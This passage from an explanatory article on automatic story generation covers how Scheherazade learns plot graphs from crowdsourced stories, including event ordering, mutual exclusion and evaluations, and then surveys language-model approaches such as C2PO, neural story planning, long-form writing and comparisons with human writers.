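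Language models have changed this step more than any other. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) prompts a model to read a whole set of stories and compile a single list of event types, then label each story using only the types on that list. This does the job that the parser, WordNet and OPTICS did together, and the stories no longer have to be written in sentences with one verb each.

### Deciding which event comes first

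The workers had to tell their stories from beginning to end, so the sentences are in the same order as the events. *A guided journey through non-interactive automatic story generation* (2021) also attributes the stories' chronological order to the strict instructions. For any two events a and b, Scheherazade can therefore take the stories that mention both and count how often a comes first.

A simple majority would be too easily misled by chance, so the program calculates a confidence. If n stories mention both events and a comes first in k of them, Li's formula is

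confidence(a before b) = [C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, k−1)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. Apart from a tiny correction, this is the probability that a fair coin, tossed n times, would come up heads fewer than k times. If the confidence is high, a coin would seldom have given so lopsided a result, and there is probably a real order. The program accepts the relation if the confidence exceeds a threshold, which works best at around 0.7.

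Suppose that ten stories mention both events. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses.

| How the ten stories split | Confidence that a comes first | Confidence that b comes first | Result at a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 with a first, 2 with b first | 967/1,024 = 0.944 | 10/1,024 = 0.010 | a before b |
| 6 with a first, 4 with b first | 637/1,024 = 0.622 | 175/1,024 = 0.171 | no order |
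| 5 each way | 385/1,024 = 0.376 | 385/1,024 = 0.376 | no order |

"No order" means that either event may come first. The graph has no arrow between them, though arrows through other events may still put them in order.

The formula that Li and colleagues published in 2012 has an extra term, C(n, k), which raises the confidence for the 8–2 split to 0.988 and for the 6–4 split to 0.827. The program would now accept an order that six stories support and four contradict. The 5–5 split gets 0.622 in both directions. The researchers wrote that any threshold above 0.5 would prevent the program from accepting both orders at once, but with this formula it could accept both at a threshold of 0.6. The thesis version does not have this problem, so the extra term may be a misprint.

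A threshold of 0.7 is fairly lenient. Scientists who test a hypothesis usually require the equivalent of 0.95, and even the 8–2 split falls just short of that. Under the thesis formula, three stories that all agree give a confidence of 0.75, which is enough for the program to accept a relation. The movie date has 56 events and therefore 1,540 pairs, so some of the accepted relations are probably accidents. With so few stories, though, a much higher threshold would also make the program reject many correct relations.

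The graph excludes rare events because too few stories connect them to other events. Li and colleagues give the example of a movie-date story in which Sally slapped John. A reader would learn something about conduct on dates from that slap, perhaps more than from the characters buying popcorn.

### Repairing the graph

The threshold leaves out some relations that ought to be there, and Scheherazade tries to restore them by checking distances. For each pair of events it compares two numbers. D_G is how many steps apart they are in the graph along the shortest path, or zero if they have no order. D_N is how many steps apart they are on average in the workers' stories. The program then calculates the mean squared graph error:

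MSGE = average of (D_G − D_N)² over the pairs of events

Suppose the graph has an arrow from "the movie ends" to "they stand up", but no arrow leading to "they leave the theater". In the stories, the couple leave two steps after the movie ends, so D_N is 2 while D_G is 0, and this pair adds 4 to the total before averaging. The program looks for an event one step after the end of the movie, finds "they stand up", and considers an arrow from there to "they leave the theater". This arrow would raise D_G to 2 and remove the pair's error. It may also change other distances, so the program adds it only if it lowers the overall error and creates no loop. The program starts with the pairs whose distances in the graph differ most from their average distances in the stories.

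Li and colleagues tried 32 combinations of settings, and the repair reduced the error by an average of 21.0% for the restaurant and 7.5% for the movie date. Some error is unavoidable. For example, people at a fast-food restaurant can choose their food before or after they get in line, so no fixed distance in a graph could match all the stories.

The measure is also an imperfect guide to graph quality. Li reports that in some situations the graphs matched human intuition better when he restored every arrow that did not create a loop, even those that increased the error.

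Loops are a separate difficulty. The stories may suggest that a comes before b, b before c, and c before a, with a reasonable number of stories behind each relation. In 2012 the program broke a simple loop by removing its weakest arrow. For the thesis Li wrote an alternative that avoids loops from the start and does not need the repair step. It gives every event a level, which is a positive whole number, and allows an arrow only from a lower number to a higher one. A loop would have to come back down at some point, so none can form. Among all the graphs that satisfy this rule, a standard optimisation program finds the one that maximises

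Σ x_ab · [log confidence(a before b) − log T]

where x_ab is 1 if the graph includes the arrow from a to b and 0 if it does not, and T is the threshold, usually only 0.5 here. This favors keeping as many arrows as possible, especially the well-supported ones. Problems of this type can become very slow to solve as they grow, but each of Li's situations took less than a second on an ordinary desktop computer.

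The optimiser keeps more arrows than thresholding and repair. In the movie-date graph, it correctly placed enjoying the movie between the movie's beginning and end, and it allowed John and Sally to talk during most of the film. In the thresholded graph, they talked only after they stood up. But the optimiser restricted too much when they could drink their sodas.

### Events that cannot share a story

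The main 2012 system did not yet handle alternatives. Its restaurant graph mixed the drive-through with eating in, so nothing in it prevented a customer from driving up to the window and also sitting down at a table. The thesis solves this with mutual information, a measure of how much the presence of one event in a story reveals about the presence of another. For events A and B it is the sum of four terms, one for each combination of present (1) and absent (0):

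MI(A, B) = C(0,0) + C(0,1) + C(1,0) + C(1,1)

Here C stands for something different from the C in the precedence test. Each term is

C(a, b) = p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b))]

where p(a, b) is the share of stories with that combination, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each event on its own.

In a hypothetical set of 60 robbery stories, 20 include John's arrest, 20 include his driving away, and none include both. If the two events were unrelated, about seven stories would include both. With natural logarithms, C(0,1) and C(1,0) are about 0.135 each, C(0,0) is about −0.10, and C(1,1) is zero, so the total is about 0.17.

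A high total shows only that two events are connected. Handing over a note and reading it would also score highly, because they tend to appear together. So the program also requires C(0,1) + C(1,0) to be greater than zero, which means that one event tends to appear when the other does not. In the invented example this sum is 0.27, and the total is well above 0.05, the threshold Li used for the bank robbery graph.

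The program occasionally marks two events as both ordered and mutually exclusive. Suppose three people wrote that John bought popcorn and then bought refreshments, while most of the others mentioned only one of the two purchases. The program might record that popcorn comes before refreshments and also that the two never appear together. When it later builds a story, it treats every arrow as a requirement, so John could buy refreshments only after buying popcorn. But buying popcorn would rule out refreshments, so no story could include them.

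To avoid this, the program makes buying popcorn optional and lets John buy refreshments only if he skips the popcorn. It makes this change only when there is no other way to reach the blocked event. If some third event rules out the popcorn and leads to the refreshments by an unobstructed path, the program leaves the graph unchanged.

### Asking 144 people about the order

To check the learned order, Li and colleagues took 30 pairs of events that were joined directly by an arrow in the movie-date graph and 29 pairs that the graph left unordered. They hired 144 workers and showed each one seven pairs. For each pair, the worker said which event was more likely to come first or that it was impossible to tell. Two of the seven pairs were control questions with obvious answers, and the researchers discarded all answers from anyone who got either one wrong.

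The workers agreed with the graph 70% of the time on pairs of events joined by an arrow, but only 28% of the time on pairs without one. Overall they agreed 53% of the time, and random answers would have agreed 33% of the time. The workers were unanimous on 12 of the 30 pairs with an arrow, and the graph had the right order for all 12. They were unanimous on only about five of the pairs without an arrow, and the graph agreed with them on one.

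The low figure for unordered pairs is partly due to the question, which asked workers which order was more *likely*, whereas the graph indicates only that neither order is required. A couple could hold hands before or after starting the popcorn, and a worker might still think one order more usual. The researchers make this point themselves, and it probably explains many of the disagreements. It is less convincing for the pairs on which every worker chose the same order, where the graph most likely missed a real relation.

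Another explanation they offer is that people begin and end their stories at different points, which leaves little evidence about the first and last events. When they removed those events, agreement on the unordered pairs rose from 28% to 33%, but agreement on the pairs with arrows fell from 70% to 60%, and overall agreement fell from 53% to 49%. The lack of evidence may be part of the problem, but this test does not establish that.

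In his thesis, Li repeated the comparison for the graph made by the optimiser. Agreement rose to 57% overall and to 34% for unordered pairs, and stayed at 70% for pairs with an arrow. On the pairs where the workers were unanimous, it rose from 76% to 88%. Li suspects that the movie date suits this method because it is fairly linear, and that a situation with more branches might not suit it.

All of these figures probably overstate how well the system works. The researchers built the graphs from groups of sentences they had sorted by hand, assuming that paid workers could one day correct the program's own groups almost perfectly. The test therefore measures how well Scheherazade orders events once they have been identified correctly. Li and colleagues note that wrongly merging two events can create loops in the graph in which strong evidence supports every arrow, and that splitting one event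 in two makes it appear to happen twice.

Li also did not test the mutual exclusions directly, because he thought workers would find them hard to judge out of context. He checked the movie-date graph himself and found the exclusions correct but incomplete. For example, the graph allowed "John drives to Sally's" and "pick Sally up" to appear together, though he considered them two descriptions of the same event.

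### What people still do by hand

Scheherazade removes the need to write rules, but someone still has to choose a situation, know enough about it to describe it to the workers, and decide which characters it needs. For a fast-food restaurant, the researchers supplied names for the customer, the cashier and other characters. They corrected small mistakes such as misspellings and stray pronouns by hand, and rejected stories they couldn't fix.

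More human work would also improve the program's groups of sentences. In a preliminary trial on the bank robbery, Li had workers pick out sentences that did not belong in a group, choose the group's best sentence as its summary, and move the rejected sentences to groups where they fitted. The groups' average "purity", the share of sentences in a group that belong together, rose from about 72% to 89.8%, close to the level at which people agree with one another. This checking is expensive. The researcher Fatima Boujarwah, whose similar procedure Li and colleagues took as a model, told them that several rounds had cost her $110 for a single script, more than the exemplar stories themselves.

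More stories of the same kind would not solve every problem. A written story puts one sentence after another, so simultaneous events look the same as events that can happen in either order. In the stories about an affair, John and Amy are lying in bed when his wife opens the door, and the program would need an extra note from the writer to detect the overlap. Scheherazade also cannot represent an event that happens more than once. Its arrows show only the order of events. If customers nearly always pay before they leave, the graph links paying to leaving with the same kind of arrow that links the start of a movie to its end.

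## How Scheherazade makes and understands stories with what it learned

A plot graph covers many more stories than the workers wrote. To make a new story, Scheherazade repeatedly lists the events that could happen next and adds one at random. It stops when it reaches an ending, which is an event with no arrows leading out of it, or when the list is empty.

An event goes on the list once all the events with arrows pointing to it have happened. The program ignores arrows from optional events and from events that an earlier choice has ruled out. It treats every other arrow as a requirement, although the workers' stories showed only the usual order of events.

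After each choice, the program removes from the graph the events that the chosen event excludes, then any event whose predecessors have all been removed. An event that has lost only some of its predecessors stays, but must now come after whatever preceded the removed ones. The program also removes an optional event once the story includes an event that should have followed it.

### A robbery, step by step

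Li and colleagues work through part of a bank robbery in their 2012 paper.

1. John has entered the bank, seen Sally, waited in line and approached her. Five events are now possible. John can give Sally a bag, pull out a gun or hand her a note, and Sally can greet John or become scared.
2. John pulls out the gun. This excludes the note, so the program removes the note and several events that depended on it. It keeps events that can also follow from the gun, such as Sally collecting the money. It removes the greeting too, which was optional and should have come before the gun.
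3. John points the gun at Sally and she screams. Next he can demand money or give her the bag, or she can become scared.
4. John demands money. He can collect it in a bag or take it directly from Sally, and each of these excludes the other.
5. Later the police arrest John or he drives away, and the story ends.

The researchers remark that nobody would expect a teller to greet a customer who has just drawn a gun. Scheherazade gets this order right without any knowledge of what a greeting is, because in the workers' stories the teller greets the customer before the gun is drawn.

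Scheherazade sometimes puts events in an odd order. In one of the two complete stories the paper prints, Sally becomes scared only after she has given John the money, and John shows her his gun after he has handed her a bag. The researchers think the graph lacks an arrow between showing the gun and handing over the bag, and that more stories might supply it.

The 2012 graph, learned from only 60 stories, has 31 events and allows at least 149,148 different stories. A later version in Li's thesis allows more than a million. Many of these must differ only in the order of a few events.

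### How people corrected the stories

*Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs*, which Li, Riedl and two co-authors published in 2013, describes the program's stories as "comparable in quality to simple stories authored by untrained humans". Li's thesis describes the evaluation behind this claim. He hired 450 workers on Mechanical Turk to edit stories about a bank robbery until they made sense. Each worker saw one story as a list of sentences and could delete or move sentences and write up to three new ones. Li planted an obviously wrong event in every story and accepted a worker's edits only if the worker removed it. The fewer edits workers made to a story, the more coherent he considered it.

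Sixty workers each edited one of the 60 human stories the program had learned from. Another 300 edited 100 generated stories, three to a story. The remaining 90 edited 30 lists of events that Li had drawn at random from the graph, ignoring its structure.

| Average per story | Human stories | Scheherazade's stories | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length before editing | 12.78 | 23.14 | 23.00 |
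| Events added | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Events deleted | 0.30 | 0.76 | 2.29 |
| Events moved | 0.57 | 4.88 | 14.67 |
| Moves per event in the story | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

The difference in additions between the human and generated stories was not statistically significant. The generated stories needed more deletions, but 64.5% of those concerned two events that few of the original writers had mentioned, John waiting in line and John opening the door. Without these events, the human stories averaged 0.28 deletions and the generated stories 0.27.

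The claim is much weaker for the order of events. Even allowing for length, the workers moved events about five times as often in the generated stories as in the human ones. Li notes that 32.3% of the moves produced an order that the graph also allows, so some workers may just have preferred it. He suspects that taste also explains some of the other moves. But taste seems unlikely to account for a fivefold difference, and order is most of what Scheherazade learns.

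The human stories were also an easy standard to match, because their writers had to use plain language and the test measured only coherence, not whether the stories were interesting.

The computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling suggested to Li that people might give up on a very incoherent story and make few changes, which would make it look better than it was. This does not seem to have happened, since the random lists received by far the most edits. Li thinks workers may even have made more changes than necessary, because he decided whether they got paid.

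Li credits the mutual exclusions with keeping incompatible events apart, and the small number of deletions is consistent with that. But he did not test a graph that lacked only the exclusions. The random lists ignored the arrows, the exclusions and the optional events, so their 2.29 deletions do not isolate the effect of the exclusions.

### Choosing what to tell, and how

The generated stories are long because the graph combines events that different people mentioned. Li therefore wrote an algorithm called EventRank, which scores how typical each event is and helps the program choose which ones to include.

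EventRank adapts PageRank, a method for ranking webpages. PageRank imagines a person who clicks on links at random and works out how often that person would land on each page. EventRank's imaginary visitor follows arrows between events instead, and goes back to a starting event after each ending. Sometimes the visitor jumps to another event, and is more likely to jump to one that many workers mentioned. Events that exclude each other lose some of this advantage. The typicality scores x satisfy

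x = [λA + (1 − λ)B] x

where A contains the probabilities of following each arrow and B the probabilities of each jump. For the robbery, Li set λ to 0.7, so the visitor jumps 30% of the time. He then scaled the scores to give the middle event a score of 1.

In a generated plot of 21 events, the five most typical were John entering the bank (2.55), John approaching Sally (4.09), Sally collecting the money (2.03), Sally putting it in a bag (2.78) and John leaving (2.74). Li calls this a "mostly intelligible summary" of a bank robbery, but the same events would describe a man withdrawing his savings equally well.

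Li's remedy is to tell the least typical events as well, on the theory that typical events establish the situation and unusual ones make it interesting. In this example, the least typical events are John driving to the bank, looking around it and pointing the gun at Sally, and Sally screaming and later crying. With these included, the story is clearly about a robbery. Li recognises that the underlying problem is EventRank's failure to consider whether an event is also typical of other situations. He left testing EventRank for later.

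*Storytelling with Adjustable Narrator Styles and Sentiments* (Li, Thakkar and colleagues, 2014) deals with how Scheherazade words its stories. The program reuses sentences that people wrote for each event. The original sentences were deliberately bland, so Li paid workers a dollar each for more detailed versions, and collected 20 for the movie date and 10 for the robbery.

To find a detailed sentence, the program estimates how probable each sentence is from how often its words appear in Google's collection of digitized books. A less probable sentence is likely to contain more information. The program also favors words that are more common in fiction than in books generally. "Softly" is about seven times as common in fiction, while "menu" is about a quarter as common. For John's escape, the most probable sentence is "John drove away." The best sentence for detail and fictional style combined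 is "John sped away, hoping to get distance between him and the cops."

The program can also choose a positive or a negative tone. Li started from an existing dictionary that rates words as positive or negative, but it contained many errors. He recalculated each word's rating by averaging the ratings of the words around it in 9,108 works of fiction, giving nearer words more weight. When Sally fills the bag, her hands tremble in the negative version, and she continues to cooperate in the positive one. Because the method rates a sentence by its individual words, it can make mistakes. It chose "John pulled out the gun, still smiling" as a positive sentence, though Li notes that a smiling criminal may be scarier than usual.

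In the last step, the program looks for a sequence in which neighboring sentences share nouns but not verbs. This makes it less likely that an object will vanish between one sentence and the next, or that an action will happen twice.

Li tested the results on 52 students, who compared three tellings of the same plot for detail, concision and interest, and another two for tone.

| What readers had to identify | Movie date | Bank robbery | Expected by chance |
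|---|---|---|---|
| Most concise telling | 90% | 75% | 33% |
| Most detailed telling | 98% | 100% | 33% |
| Most interesting telling | 88% | 81% | 33% |
| Positive and negative tellings | 87% | 92% | 50% |

Readers recognised the intended effect most of the time. Tone was harder to detect in single sentences, where 71% of readers' choices matched the program's. The original dictionary matched 60%, so Li's corrections to it helped. But he had also corrected the order of events by hand, so that plot mistakes would not influence readers. The test therefore shows that the program can choose suitable sentences for a sound plot. It could not reliably produce such a plot by itself.

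### Letting a player choose

The graph can also run an interactive game, Scheherazade-IF, in which the player takes the part of one of the characters, such as John or Sally. The program works out the possible events as before and offers the player those that belong to that character. If only other characters can act, it picks one of their events at random. If both the player and other characters can act, it gives the player five seconds to choose before picking one of the other characters' events. The police may therefore arrive if the robber hesitates near the end. Early choices can also affect what happens later. For instance, if John covers his face before he goes in, Sally will not greet him.

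Guzdial, Harrison and colleagues, in *Crowdsourcing Open Interactive Narrative*, tested this version on 120 people, who each played a bank robbery and a movie date. A third of them played with the graphs Scheherazade had learned. Another third had graphs that Guzdial, with advice from outside experts, had corrected by hand until he could not improve them. The rest had graphs with random arrows and exclusions. All three versions used the same events, which the researchers described in sentences they had written.

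Afterwards the players read a record of their game and marked everything that did not make sense, such as opening the bank's door after entering the bank.

| Median number of errors marked | Corrected graph | Learned graph | Random graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank robbery | 3 | 3 | 12.5 |
| Movie date | 3 | 10 | 18.5 |
| Movie date without its first four events | 3 | 5 | 15 |

For the robbery, the learned graph did as well as the corrected one. Players' ratings of how well they understood the story, how much they enjoyed it and how active a role they could take also did not differ significantly.

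The movie date went less well. The researchers calculate how far the learned graph had got from the random level to the human one, which here is

(18.5 − 10) / (18.5 − 3) = 54.8%

Guzdial and colleagues blame the beginning of the date, where the workers started their stories at different points and so left the program little evidence. A player could meet Sally at the theater and then have to drive to her home before the story would continue. Without the first four events, the figure rises to 83.3%. When they instead removed four events at random, ten times, the average rose only to 56.5%, so the beginning seems to have been the main problem.

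People who played the date story understood it less well with the learned graph than with the corrected one and felt less able to take an active part, though they enjoyed it about as much. Guzdial had to keep the events Scheherazade had learned when correcting the graph, and the researchers have no doubt that a human author could have written something more creative. They also concluded that writing interactive stories by hand was still the most cost-effective method.

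### Working out what a story left out

Scheherazade can also use a plot graph to infer events that a story does not mention. One of Li's examples has John cover his face, enter a bank and later run away. Did he demand money? The program generates all the stories that the graph allows, keeps those that contain the events it has read about, and calculates

P(query) = (stories with the known events and the query) / (stories with the known events)

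where the query is the event in question. SAM filled such gaps too, but without probabilities.

The calculation treats every possible story as equally likely, which Li admits may not be true. Suppose the part of a graph in which John uses a gun allows only one order of events, and the part in which he uses a note allows three. If a story mentions neither, the program will calculate a 75% probability that John used a note, even if most of the workers wrote about guns.

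Generating every story also takes a long time. Li proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. He saved some work by first removing events that the known events rule out. On randomly generated graphs, this reduced the number of stories by about 30%, though the answer was wrong in up to 3% of cases.

Purdy and Riedl, in *Reading Between the Lines*, avoid generating the stories. Their program matches each sentence of a story to an event in the graph, mostly by comparing verbs and nouns. For each pair of matched events, it then considers what could have happened between them. An event that must come before the second of the pair is certain, unless the graph offers an alternative to it. An event with no fixed order relative to the first is very likely if nothing excludes it. An event that comes after the first but needn't come before the second is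 less likely the farther it is from the first. Finally, the program discards any event that another event in the story rules out.

The program gives rough answers (certainty, high confidence, near 50% or low confidence) rather than exact probabilities. To test it, Purdy and Riedl took 2,000 stories that the restaurant and robbery graphs allowed, removed events at random, and checked whether the program put each missing event in the same category as the full count of stories would. It did so 74% of the time for the restaurant and 70% for the robbery, compared with 25% for random guesses.

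The new method took about 1% of the time that the full count needed. When the computer had generated and saved all the stories beforehand, the new method was only 7 to 20 times faster for the robbery, and between half as fast and 8 times faster for the restaurant. But the full count soon becomes impractical. The complete robbery graph allowed over 30 million stories, and the researchers had to remove six events to bring the number down to 127,116.

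The accuracy figures measure agreement with the graph, not with people. If the graph is wrong about robberies, a program that matches it perfectly will be wrong too. Purdy and Riedl also did not test the matching of sentences to events, and errors at that stage would lower the accuracy.

### Causes, goals and surprises

Each plot graph covers one situation, and nothing connects one graph to another. The program therefore cannot tell a story that combines two situations, such as John robbing a bank to pay for a date with Sally. Li and Riedl (2015), in *Scheherazade*, add that the method needs a topic on which a crowd can generally agree about the main events and their order.

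Scheherazade could not explain John's reasons even if it had both graphs, because the graphs contain no goals of the kind Riedl and Young's planner required. John demands money in its stories because the workers who wrote about robberies had him do so.

The graphs contain no causes either. Li thought causes would be useful, but workers tend to leave out the most obvious ones, and it is hard to say what counts as a cause. In his example, a train comes off a faulty rail. The accident would not have happened if the train had been slower or lighter, but most people would blame the rail, because trains are normally fast and heavy and rails are not normally faulty. On this view, a program needs to know what is normal before it can identify causes. A plot graph might supply some of that knowledge, though Li did not try this.

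The graph records what normally happens, so the stories made from it are seldom interesting. The program can combine parts of different people's stories in ways that none of them wrote, which Li argues is a form of creativity, but it uses only events that several people mentioned. Guzdial and colleagues acknowledge that their system tends towards an average understanding of a situation. They suggest asking workers, for example, what could go wrong on a date and how people would deal with it, but the program would still learn only the mishaps that several workers thought of.

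## Generating stories with language models

Scheherazade needs a new batch of stories for each situation. A neural network trained on a large, varied collection of stories might avoid this, because it could generate the next event in a story on any topic the collection covers.

### Records, storylines and wants

In a 2018 paper, Lara Martin, Riedl and colleagues first reduced each sentence to a short abstract record of its event. "John bought a ticket" might become little more than "person, get, object". Many different sentences then share one record, so each record appears often enough for a network to learn what tends to follow it. They used a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before, to predict the next record. A second network turned the records back into sentences. The first network did roughly the job of a plot graph,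 but because it had no arrows or exclusions, it could make an event unlikely but could not rule it out.

Plan-and-Write, which Lili Yao and colleagues presented in 2019, took a title, listed a keyword for each sentence of a short story, and then wrote the sentences from the list. A person could check the list before the program wrote the story, but the list included no reasons why one event should lead to the next.

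Ammanabrolu, Cheung and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Storytelling via Causal, Commonsense Plot Ordering*, tried to supply the reasons that link events in a plot. Their program, C2PO, takes a few plot points from an existing story and invents what happens between them. It relies on COMET, a language model trained on 877,000 if-then statements about everyday life. COMET can predict what a character will probably want to do after an event and probably needed to do before it. C2PO works forwards from one plot point through the character's wants and backwards from the next through the character's needs. It then joins the two sets of events at the most probable link, and any path through the resulting graph is a plot. The researchers took the idea of a branching graph from Li's work, but did not pay workers to write stories for it.

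C2PO links story events through soft causal relations, which depend on what a reader would expect. For example, if John dislikes Xavier and wants to fight him, he will probably want a weapon. A planner like Riedl and Young's instead uses strict requirements, such as that John cannot shoot Xavier without a gun.

The sample stories show the limits of relying on everyday expectations. Each step C2PO adds is something people do, but a detective or a wicked queen is interesting for doing something else. In one story, Sherlock Holmes notices a pair of trouser knees and later taps the ground in front of a shop. C2PO connects the two events by having him want to clean up, take a shower, get ready and walk to the store. In Conan Doyle's story, the dirty knees are a clue that a man has been digging a tunnel. In a version of *Snow White*, the furious queen tries to relax and wants a nap before she turns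 up at the dwarfs' house.

### Sally is at the store

Ye, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Story Planning*, returned to Riedl and Young's approach of planning from the ending, but without a hand-written list of actions. Their program gets an event's preconditions by prompting the language model GPT-J. In their main example, the ending is "Sally shot John".

1. The program asks what must be true before Sally can shoot John. She needs a gun, for instance, and it has to be loaded.
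2. It asks how Sally got the gun. The model's answer, that she bought it from the store, becomes a new event.
3. Buying the gun has preconditions too, including "Sally is at the store" and "Sally has money".
4. The program asks how Sally got to the store, and the model answers that she walked. The program adds the walk to the plot, with a causal link showing that it makes "Sally is at the store" true.
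5. The search continues until the only conditions left are ones the user has declared true from the start or ones the program's rules say need no explanation.

Sally walks to the store, buys the gun, drives home and loads it. John drives to his own home and then to hers. They argue, and she shoots him.

Step 1 covers six kinds of precondition: an object the character must have, the place where she must be, the condition of an object, how the event became possible, an earlier dealing between two characters, and a reason. Each kind has its own prompt, with seven worked examples and an eighth left blank for the model to complete. Some of the answers need correcting. Asked what John needs to clean a table, GPT-J gives "nothing" a higher probability than "cleaning cloth", simply because "nothing" is a commoner phrase. The program therefore ranks most answers by

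P(answer | question, domain) / P(answer | domain)

which favors answers that the question makes more likely than they would otherwise be.

Ye and colleagues did not model effects that make a condition false, so their program cannot detect the error when Sally walks to the store, leaving her car at home, and then drives back. In the *Aladdin* world, it could let a dead genie cast a spell. Ye and colleagues argue that a language model cannot guarantee a complete list of preconditions anyway, and that readers fill in many of the gaps. The program also discards any reason containing "want" or "need", since "John wants to buy a gun" adds no new event. Riedl and Young's planner, by contrast, required such goals.

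To test coherence, the researchers generated plots for 50 titles and prompted a larger model, GPT-3, to identify which earlier event, if any, had made each event possible. GPT-3 found one for 85.71% of the events in the planner's stories, 75.11% in C2PO's and 71.43% when GPT-J wrote the whole story. Human-written stories scored 85.39%. But the stories were only about four events long, and the test involved no human readers. The test also favored the planner, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because the planner had added most of its events to make a later event possible. GPT-3's judgments were also lenient. When the researchers replaced an event with one from an unrelated story, GPT-3 still found a supposed cause 29% of the time.

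### Longer stories

Current language models can write a fluent short story from a one-line request, without a planner. Long stories are harder. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested stayed reasonably close to requested lengths below about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) but fell short of longer targets. Some of the tested models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so newer models may do better.

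Many systems begin with an outline and expand it, as Plan-and-Write did. Others give the model a record of the story's world to consult. NarraWorld, the system in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), keeps this record in a structured memory. Human readers gave its stories an average of 84.5 out of 100, compared with 80.5 for a system with another kind of memory and 80.1 for a method called Full Context. Full Context scored higher than NarraWorld on the consistency of the story's world, 88 to 86, although one would expect a memory to help most there. The comparison covered only 15 stories, and two readers of the same story typically differed by 7.5 points on plot and 9 on style, more than the gap between the systems.

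Several models can also divide the work. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) uses cooperating models to write a story around its characters, and compares the result with a single model and two earlier systems at 20 and 100 pages. Language models scored the stories. The researchers read a sample of the verdicts and mostly agreed with them, though agreeing with a verdict is easier than reaching the same one independently. The system in *Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (2026) generates each character's first-person account of events, then builds a third-person story from details in those accounts. Three professional writers compared 30 of its stories with a plain model's and tended to prefer the system's.

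Another approach is to change the model itself. Developers can train a reward model to predict which stories people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to make the writing model score well. *StoryAlign* (2026) covers how to build and test reward models for stories. The method depends on a reliable judge, but the AI judge tested in *POLARIS* (2026), which presents a small model for writing long stories, was often inconsistent. The judge saw pairs of stories in both orders. When its own scores for two stories were within five points of each other, one version of the judge picked the same winner both times in only 31% of pairs, and another in 58%. Random choice would give 50%, so the first version was often choosing by position. Agreement reached 87% and 99% when the scores were more than 60 points apart.

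On the same paper's measure of story quality, its nine-billion-parameter model scored 52.1, a general model of that size scored 18.5, and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 72.4. GPT-5.4 judged all the stories, including its own.

### Against trained writers

All of these systems were compared with other programs. Comparisons with human writers mostly use short texts. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 study in which ten creative writers applied 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity to 48 stories. They judged the models' stories less creative than those by professional writers. *Fabula* (2026) summarises writers' complaints about language models: repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable, overly moralistic endings.

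In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a larger test. They hired 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programs, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. Readers then compared a human passage with a machine passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one and the one closer to the author's style. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people.

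The experts strongly preferred the human passages. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that writers, apparently the same group, chose the human passages in 82.7% of cases. General readers had no clear preference on style and slightly favored the machine passages on quality, choosing them 50% to 62% of the time depending on the model.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, meaning that they trained it further, on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one at a time.

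| Estimated chance that a reader picks the fine-tuned model's passage | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Better written | 58% | 70% |

The experts' preference reversed when the passages came from fine-tuned models. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the density of clichés explained part of the experts' dislike of passages from ordinary prompting. A program that detects machine-written text recognised 97% of those passages but only 3% of the ones from fine-tuned models.

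Fine-tuning on the imitated author's books gives the model an advantage that ordinary users don't have, and imitation is a task that suits it. The instructions also described each passage's content in detail, so the models did not have to invent much of a plot. The result is good evidence that a model can write a page of literary prose that trained readers like, but it doesn't show much about whether a model can sustain a story for 300 pages, which Chakrabarty and colleagues thought the models of the time could not do without human help.

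In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, general readers said they chose passages that flowed or were easy to follow, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and how much they learned of a character's inner life. General readers hardly agreed with one another, so an average score from such readers could hide very different tastes.

### The same story again

A language model can repeat the same plot details across stories written from one prompt, though a reader who sees only one of them may find it original. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the start of a very short story by Kafka, in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. In 50 of them the policeman tells the man to take the second left, in 18 he tells him to take the second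 right, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark.

From these 100 continuations, Scheherazade would have learned a clear script for asking directions. The policeman in them also behaves as people think a policeman should. Kafka's ending depends on the reader sharing that expectation, so a model that always meets it has learned the norm but would not write an ending like Kafka's.

To measure repetition, Xu and colleagues cut a story into segments of 30 or 50 words. At each point they had the model write 20 alternative continuations from the text so far, and used GPT-4 to check whether a later segment's plot element appeared in them, ignoring names and small details. The score for segment i is

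SGᵢ = −(Σ λʲ · log pᵢⱼ) / (Σ λʲ)

where pᵢⱼ is the share of continuations containing a similar element when the model has seen only the first j segments, and the sums run over every j before i. Because λ is 0.9, repetition counts for more when the model had less of the story to go on. If one continuation in twenty repeats an element at every point, the element scores about 3.0. If half of them do, it scores about 0.7.

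The researchers scored 100 human stories, half from an online forum and half summaries of television episodes, along with stories that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 wrote from the same openings. The human stories scored much higher. LLaMA-3's plot elements were also almost as common in GPT-4's continuations as in its own. As a check, four people rated how surprising they found 159 segments, and their average rating correlated moderately with the score (0.55). This correlation was higher than any one person's correlation with the other three.

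The score can also guide the writing. For one prompt, the researchers generated 100 candidates for each segment and kept the least predictable. This took about 2,000 times as many calls to the model, and the story still scored 6.4 points below the human one.

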